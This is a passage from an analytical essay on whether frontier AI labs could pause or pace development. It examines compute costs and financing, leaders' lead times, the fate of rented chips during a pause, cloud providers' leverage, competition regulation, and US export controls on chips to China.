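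These are counts of models, and one lab can release several in a year, so there will be far fewer developers. The forecast also shows how quickly a fixed threshold stops identifying the frontier. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, they got a stable median of 14 to 16 a year. Even that definition of the frontier is generous, since it includes models trained with a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

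### What it costs to join

The cost of a research program has risen every year. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Staff and data are also expensive. Compute accounted for only about $8 billion of OpenAI's roughly $19 billion in research and development expenses in 2025.

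The cost of individual training runs is harder to track because labs now publish little about them. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that frontier runs grew four- to fivefold each year over the past decade. Chips became about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At those rates, the computing cost of a frontier run would have at least tripled annually, but there is too little data since early 2025 to show whether this has continued.

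A newcomer could also build its own data centers. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it at up to $50 billion. At Epoch AI's price, a company using Nvidia's GB200 chips would need roughly $55 billion to match the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have several times that much compute by the time the company finished building.

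The newcomer would also have to compete for chips, power and construction crews with much larger buyers. Hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and is forecast to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

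Few companies have this much cash, but a lab can use chips without buying them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic did so. The company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion. The largest part, $34.5 billion, is for a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when these chips sell, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, and the unprotected part pays 8.5 percent.

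Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at frontier labs, but The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, describes capital as the main bottleneck. The two views may apply to different borrowers. Anthropic had fast-growing revenue, and its suppliers expected to benefit from its growth. A startup with no popular product would probably have to pay higher interest or raise more of the money by selling shares.

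Money also buys a newcomer a smaller place at the frontier than it used to. A fleet of 100,000 H100e was about a quarter the size of OpenAI's in December 2024, but 6 percent a year later. A lot of compute is still outside the leading labs, but their share of the world total is rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, keep growing a third faster than the total, and reach 80 percent within five years. The rise is unlikely to be that neat, but even half of it would leave much less compute for a newcomer to rent.

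### Who joined late and who fell back

xAI is the best example of a late entrant. The company, founded in 2023, trained Grok 2 on 20,000 chips rented from Oracle in 2024. That September it opened the first part of its own Memphis data center, with 100,000 chips, and it spent about $6 billion on the site during the year. In July 2025, Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the highest score on Epoch AI's index. Entering the race had taken about two years, with a great deal of money and unusually fast construction.

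Staying near the frontier proved harder for xAI. Its best model was about 4 points behind in February 2026. That July, Grok 4.5 scored 153.9, a score the frontier had passed about seven months earlier and was now at 162.5. xAI had the least compute of the five labs, which may help explain why it fell behind, but the index can't distinguish the effect of less compute from that of weaker methods or a smaller staff.

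Meta had much more compute but still fell behind. Its largest Llama 3.1 model was about one point behind the frontier in July 2024. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points behind, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model in that series. Meta then reorganized its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, recruited researchers from rivals, and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was 6 points behind. An updated version in July was 8 points behind because the frontier had advanced.

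A lab can improve greatly on its own previous model without advancing the frontier. When Meta relaunched, Muse Spark scored 19.5 points above Maverick, a gain larger than a year's progress at the frontier, but it did not raise the frontier. Meta may have trained unreleased models in between, so its researchers may have made that gain in several steps.

By contrast, no model released between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026 raised the frontier by more than 3.2 points. Anthropic set the most recent record in that period with Claude Fable 5, which raised the frontier by 0.8 points but scored 4.8 points above Anthropic's previous best released model. The largest gains in the public record over a lab's own previous best therefore tend to come from labs that are catching up. These labs can buy a large amount of compute or adopt several proven methods at once, and they have a strong reason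 to do both.

Mistral, a French lab, has dropped much further back. In July 2024, its best model was within 2.5 points of the frontier. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning named Mistral, xAI and Inflection as newcomers that had joined the established labs at the frontier. By April 2026, Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind, at a level the frontier had passed 16 months earlier.

New labs keep entering. Thinking Machines, an American startup, had a model that scored 150.2 in July 2026, about nine months behind the frontier and 4 points behind Meta. Reflection AI, another startup, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips. Some Chinese labs were closer to the frontier than either Meta or SpaceXAI, despite export controls. So the number of labs within a year of the lead can grow even while most of them can't afford to take it.

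### How many weeks ahead is the leader?

The delay limit in the simple model depends on how far ahead the leading lab is, which can be estimated roughly from Epoch AI's index. For each model that set a new record between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the table shows how long it took another lab to release a model within half a point of it. Half a point is about two weeks of progress at the frontier and is far less than the uncertainty in any single score.

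| Record-setting model | Released | First model from another lab within half a point | Lead in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 23 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 15 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 6 |
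| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 |

The median lead is nine weeks, long enough for a six-week pause if rivals don't speed up. But two of the ten leads lasted three weeks or less, and a leader cannot know in advance whether its own will be that short.

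GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. By Epoch AI's count in August 2026, no model since had led for even four months. In 2023, OpenAI could probably have delayed the frontier by many months on its own. Globaia, a site that charts the index, counts 12 times since GPT-4's release that one lab has taken the record from another.

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic led the index and were within a point of each other, much too close for it to rank them reliably. SpaceXAI and Meta were about seven months behind. DeepMind's best model was about ten weeks behind when it came out in February, and by late July DeepMind had released nothing that scored higher. One release can close such a gap, and DeepMind has since moved on to its Gemini 4 models.

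The Arena ranking, in which people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer, puts the labs in a different order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 Elo points of each other in March 2026. Anthropic was first and OpenAI fourth, but a gap of that size means that people would prefer Anthropic's model only about 53 percent of the time. xAI was second, though it was several points behind on Epoch AI's index. Users' preferences in ordinary conversations are probably a weaker measure of a model's ability to do long technical work, so the Arena likely makes the field look closer than it is.

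Release dates can also misstate a lab's lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it the following April. Its lead was about 29 weeks measured from the announcement, instead of 12 measured from the release. Rivals may also have had unreleased models, so leads based on release dates can be too long as well as too short. A lab deciding whether to pause has to estimate how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

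These gaps do not follow compute closely. At the end of 2025, Anthropic matched OpenAI with perhaps two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, while Meta was months behind with nearly as much compute as Anthropic. The effective number of 4.5 therefore overstates how many labs could take the lead within weeks. It is more useful as a count of labs with the resources to attempt a large jump, and those that are behind may be the most likely to try.

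### How debt and investors make restraint more expensive

The labs already at the frontier have secured their compute partly by committing to future payments. Anthropic's lease on the Google chips runs for five years. To repay the $34.5 billion debt in that time, its payments would have to average nearly $7 billion a year before interest. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion. The data centers that will house the chips have initial leases of ten years. These commitments made sense only if revenue grew very quickly, which it did, passing an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026.

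Fixed payments make some kinds of restraint more expensive than others. A lab that finishes a model and holds it back gives up sales while its lease payments continue, and customers may leave if a rival releases something better. A lab that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers, which may even improve its finances for a few months. Advancing in frequent small steps might cost the least, because the lab always has something new to sell. The debt mostly hurts labs that fall behind, so restraint becomes expensive when rivals don't share it.

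Shareholders add to the pressure. Frontier labs have depended on outside money because they spend more than they earn. Anthropic's own optimistic projection for 2025 was an operating loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, according to Epoch AI. By July 2026 the company was valued at $965 billion and was preparing for a stock market listing, as Park reports for the news site Forkast. The valuation was about 20 times the company's annual rate of revenue two months earlier. Investors at that price are paying mainly for future growth, so a long slowdown could make it harder to raise more money.

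However, investors do not always reward speed. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that by April 2026, demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its enormous spending on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. A lab could win approval from such investors by training more cheaply, without necessarily making smaller advances in capability.

The hyperscalers that supply the labs have less room for a slowdown than they once had, because their finances are tighter and they need customers for the capacity they are building. According to an Epoch AI analysis, their capital spending was growing at about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow at 23 percent (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*). On that trend, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company,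 raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending had fallen to $1.2 billion over twelve months, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

The lenders' arrangements would keep a lab's chips in use if it stopped paying. If Anthropic defaults on its lease, Broadcom can take the lease over or arrange a sale of the equipment. Anthropic would lose the compute, but another company could use it to train a model.

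## If a lab holds back, who gets its rented chips?

A lab that holds back will probably keep most of its rented chips and use them for something else, such as serving customers. It usually has to pay for them anyway, so a pause of a few weeks gives rivals little extra compute. Over a year or more, rivals can rent the chips the lab gives up and buy the new ones it doesn't order.

### Who owns the chips

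OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Meta had about a tenth. These figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI hardly appears in them, although it was one of the largest users of compute.

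If a lab holds back and gives up rented chips, their owner decides who gets them next. When the lab is part of a larger company, that company can reassign the lab's chips without a contract having to end. If Google DeepMind trained less, Google could use the spare chips for search and advertising, or rent them to other labs, including Anthropic. About half of Google's machine-learning compute already goes to its cloud business. Meta had no cloud business in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, so its spare chips would more likely have gone to recommending posts and advertisements.

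In May 2026 SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceXAI was moving its own training to the newer Colossus 2, and SpaceX called the deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. The deal shows how readily one frontier lab's unused chips can end up with a rival, although SpaceXAI wasn't exercising restraint.

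### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed the terms of its largest contracts in its IPO prospectus. The table combines details from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
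| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over the contracts, these total about $34 billion a year. The SpaceX rental is the contract Anthropic can leave most easily, but it will cost more than those minimums combined, at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

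None of these contracts is exclusive, since Anthropic buys from all four companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right for Microsoft to make the first offer on new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI has since spread its business across several cloud providers. Its contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, reportedly over about five years from 2027. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published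 cancellation terms, so it is harder to predict what would happen to its chips in a slowdown.

### What a lab can do with chips it stops training on

A lab that holds back would most likely use its rented chips to serve customers while demand is strong. Anthropic was short of capacity in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long contracts. Chips taken off a training run could have replaced some of those rentals or served more customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a larger shift might look like. In that example, pacing cuts capability research from 66 percent of a lab's compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to customers.

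This use keeps the chips away from rivals and may take customers from them. But the lab can easily reverse it, and the extra revenue can pay for a larger training run later. The lab also needs a model that people want. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a rival released a much better model during a pause, the paused lab could soon have more chips than its customers need.

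Safety research is probably the best use of the chips, because it keeps them from rivals and may make the next model safer, but it may not need all of them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work when it delayed pretraining its next model. A group that size can use a lot of compute on tests and experiments, but it would struggle to use all of a cluster built for pretraining. Some safety work also improves capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful.

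A lab could also leave the chips idle. This would limit its own progress as much as any other option, and cost more than most. If everything covered by the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums went unused for six weeks, Anthropic would still pay nearly $4 billion. It has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford that, but it has little reason to leave chips idle while customers are waiting.

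Paying the minimum might not keep the chips from rivals. A promise to spend a certain amount does not by itself reserve particular chips. If Anthropic ordered less than the minimum and paid the difference, Google or Amazon might be able to rent the unused capacity to another lab and be paid twice for it.

Anthropic will have firmer control over chips that it leases for its own use. It has started leasing chips in dedicated data centers, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five years, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. For one of its chip leases, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Paying in notes would make a pause easier to get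 through, though Anthropic would owe more later.

Finally, the lab could give the chips up. Cape Fear Advisors, which analyzes company filings, expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX rental first, because it is expensive and easy to end. But ending either rental agreement takes 90 days' notice, about twice as long as a six-week pause. Anthropic cannot give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other, so it would keep the chips until at least early April.

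The chips would probably go to another frontier lab. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e of capacity, which would add about 27 percent to what SpaceXAI had in mid-2026. Another candidate is Google, which already has a contract to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. In November, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Google wanted more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

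A lab could release chips to rivals without meaning to. Suppose Anthropic moves its training chips to serving customers and no longer needs its short-term rentals. It keeps every chip it used for training, but the rentals it drops become available to SpaceXAI or Google. Anyone tracking only the training chips would miss this.

### How much of the restraint rivals can undo

Suppose a lab cuts its research compute by C, a share a of that compute goes to rivals, and the rivals use a share b of what they receive for research. The industry's total research compute then falls by C × (1 − ab). It falls by the full C if rivals get none of the compute, and doesn't fall if they get all of it and use it all for research.

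Suppose three labs each use 500,000 H100e for research, and one cuts back by 200,000. The table shows what happens if the lab keeps those chips for other work, or if a single rival gets them all.

| What happens to the 200,000 H100e | Research compute of the rival that could receive them | Industry total for research |
|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps them for customers | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| The rival takes them and uses half for research | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
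| The rival takes them and uses all for research | 700,000 | 1,500,000 |

In the last case, the restrained lab has increased its rival's research compute by 40 percent. If progress were proportional to research compute, a rival that needed seven weeks to catch up would now need five. That probably overstates the effect, since a lab also needs ideas, data and staff. But a leader that gives up chips can still shorten the lead that allows it to pause.

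Some of the chips might go to companies other than frontier labs, since the five largest labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But frontier labs are the most likely customers for very large blocks of capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire tracks. Rental prices per chip-hour also rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from those two labs.

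In a long slowdown, the chips the lab never orders could matter more than those it gives up. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, two-thirds of the compute in use a year from now is not yet running. A lab that kept all its current chips but stopped expanding would leave a large part of the new supply to others.

Anthropic has some freedom to expand more slowly. Of its $895.4 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments, about $213.8 billion depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or can be terminated. Nearly all of that amount would be due after September 2027. In its dedicated data centers, Anthropic secures the space early but waits to commit to chips until it knows how many it needs. These terms make sense for a company unsure of future demand, but if Anthropic slowed down for long, many new chips could go to rivals.

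A lab that wants its restraint to last should therefore be slow to give up capacity, and should perhaps keep expanding. But other labs may see a growing fleet as preparation for a jump. The lab could reassure them by publishing how it divides its compute, but they would need a way to check. Dean and Larsen argue that simple logs of each chip's activity would be too easy to manipulate, and that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

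### Could cloud companies enforce restraint?

Cloud companies have some power over the labs that rent from them. They know how many chips a customer has, and a lab would find it hard to hide a training run that used 100,000 of them for weeks. The cloud companies could refuse to sell a lab more capacity or deliver it late. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could do something similar for commercial reasons. They also compete with Anthropic, and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

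Existing contracts limit that power. If Amazon refused to provide capacity it had promised, Anthropic might be able to end the contract, and Amazon would lose most of its $110 billion. SpaceX has more freedom, because from early 2027 it can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Musk has already said SpaceX "might need" the compute "back". But if SpaceX then used the chips to train its own models, it would speed up its own AI development while slowing Anthropic's.

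A single provider could not stop a determined lab for long. OpenAI rents from at least five companies, and Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips in different clouds. The five hyperscalers could do much more together, but others owned 29 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That came to nearly 6 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI was using, though it was spread among many owners. Competitors that agreed to cut off a customer could also break antitrust law, unless the government had ordered them to do it.

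Providers would be better at limiting the size of a training run than the size of a jump in capability, because a lab with a much better training method could make a large jump on the same number of chips.

Providers also have strong financial reasons not to restrain their customers. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon equals about 19 percent of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September.

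Their investments in the labs also reward growth. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, but can delay some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion portions that become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic could meet both conditions by serving more people with its existing models, without building more capable ones. These terms therefore favor a lab that trains less and sells more over one that leaves its chips idle or stops expanding.

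A company that owns part of several labs might, in theory, prefer that they didn't race. It gains less than the owner of a single lab would when one overtakes another, and it could lose on all of them if the race ended in disaster. Shared ownership would work like lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams take fewer risks if losing bothers them less. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and it also owns shares in Anthropic.

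These stakes give investors a lot to gain but little formal control. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper when investors valued the company at $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The company was later valued at well over twice as much. But the preferred shares that Google and Amazon bought in 2026 carry no votes. Their agreements also limit Google to 14.99 percent of the company and Amazon to 12 percent, though either can waive its own limit. They could press Anthropic to slow down, but they also profit from selling it more compute. Cloud companies therefore seem more likely to weaken a lab's restraint than to enforce it, unless a law requires them to act.

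### What competition regulators have done

Competition regulators have examined these partnerships mainly because a cloud company might use them to gain too much power over a lab or shut out its rivals. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, along with some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. They also found that the labs had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services.

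The FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers, make it costly for a lab to change providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The study did not conclude that any partnership broke the law. Its findings suggest that providers had more influence over a lab that depended on one or two of them, as OpenAI did on Microsoft until that month.

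Regulators have mostly left the partnerships in place since then. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. It had reached similar decisions about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. Also in March 2025, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. It asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

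Remedies for the FTC staff's concerns could make restraint harder to enforce. A lab that can easily switch providers is less exposed to one supplier's commercial pressure, but it can also leave if a supplier tries to slow it down.

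## Do export controls keep the number of rivals small?

US export controls have left Chinese labs with much less compute than American ones, which probably keeps them further behind the frontier. The controls do not reduce the number of American labs, which would be the first to overtake a cautious leader. The controls therefore matter most if the American labs all slow down together, because Chinese labs would then be the next to catch up.

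Compute is easier to withhold than most other things a lab needs. American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that China has plenty of data, skilled people and manufacturing capacity, but compute is scarce and depends on supply chains that governments can control. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments can reduce what Chinese labs buy now by limiting chip sales, and what Chinese factories make later by limiting sales of chipmaking machines.

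In Gan's model, a follower short of compute took 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, while a follower with equal compute took 4.4 months. If the model's untested inputs are right, a follower's shortage of compute gives the leader more than seven extra months in which to pause.

### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. It also restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower links, which it could sell to China without a license. In October 2023, the department extended the license requirement to these versions by dropping the link-speed test and setting new limits on processing power. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, has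 only about 15 percent of the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it useful for running models. In December 2024, the department added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

The Biden administration issued a much broader rule in January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The caps would have limited how many chips data centers in countries such as Malaysia could rent to Chinese customers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule.

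Policy on individual chips then changed several times. The Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025. By then, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said the US would allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considers the H200 far more powerful than any other AI chip that American companies sell to China. Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A, a Chinese version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

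Park reports that the US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, in May 2026, but the deals stalled because Beijing had not cleared them. In early December, Washington was still deciding on H200 sales case by case. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must show that these sales will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

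### The three bills Amodei supports

Amodei wants Congress to tighten the controls through three bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). All three would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. In negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted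 machines in China, so companies could still service them with US permission.

The bills have not yet become law. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described plans to fold them into the Senate's version of the NDAA. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them in the final package. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, and lawmakers could release the text within days. The bills have a good chance because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. But a year earlier, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, and *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) opposes new chip provisions as harmful to the American industry.

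The Blackwell ban would mostly write existing policy into law, since Trump has already declined to sell the B30A. The provision on remote use could change more, because Chinese companies can now legally rent advanced chips abroad in most cases. The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on how the Commerce Department carried it out. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to require a tracking method. The department could also choose periodic audits, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips or bring some back.

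### How much compute China has

The table compares China's main sources of compute with two American benchmarks. All figures except the range for rented chips come from Epoch AI or follow from its estimates.

| Compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips China bought legally or made itself, through 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Chips smuggled into China, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Chips Chinese companies could be renting from American cloud providers | 670,000–9 million |
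| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

Including smuggled chips, all of China had slightly less than 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone. Many companies shared that compute and used much of it to serve customers or run other businesses, so probably no Chinese lab had a research program as large as OpenAI's.

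Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen, according to Epoch AI. Including smuggled chips would raise that figure to about 8 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later count from customs records, in which about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the US. Both figures for China are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and attempts two separate estimates, one from the supply of chips and one from how much compute China's models would need.

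The controls are probably not the only reason for the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought fewer chips even in an open market. But a lab short of chips also has less to sell, and companies such as Alibaba can use money from their other businesses to buy chips. Nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls.

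### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Its strongest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the high end of the estimate. The gap in usable computing power is wider, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps a larger share of each chip busy.

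Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips, and that about 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000, which Huawei designed for one stage of answering prompts, will use slower memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

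Analysts disagree about how quickly Chinese memory will improve. Epoch AI considers it two generations behind, while Futurum, a market research firm, puts the gap at one generation in *Escape Velocity* and expects another advance in 2027. If Futurum is right, Huawei could make more chips than Epoch AI predicts, but the chips would still be slow. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects the controls on chipmaking machines to keep SMIC at that disadvantage until at least 2030.

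Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. For work that depends on memory speed, its newest chip may perform as well per dollar as Nvidia's. But Huawei has few chips to connect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

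### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted from legitimate buyers, adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, and got a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents. In the second, it estimated sales on China's gray market from the number of dealers and how much each one sold, and got a median of about 700,000. The estimates are uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and reporters find about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

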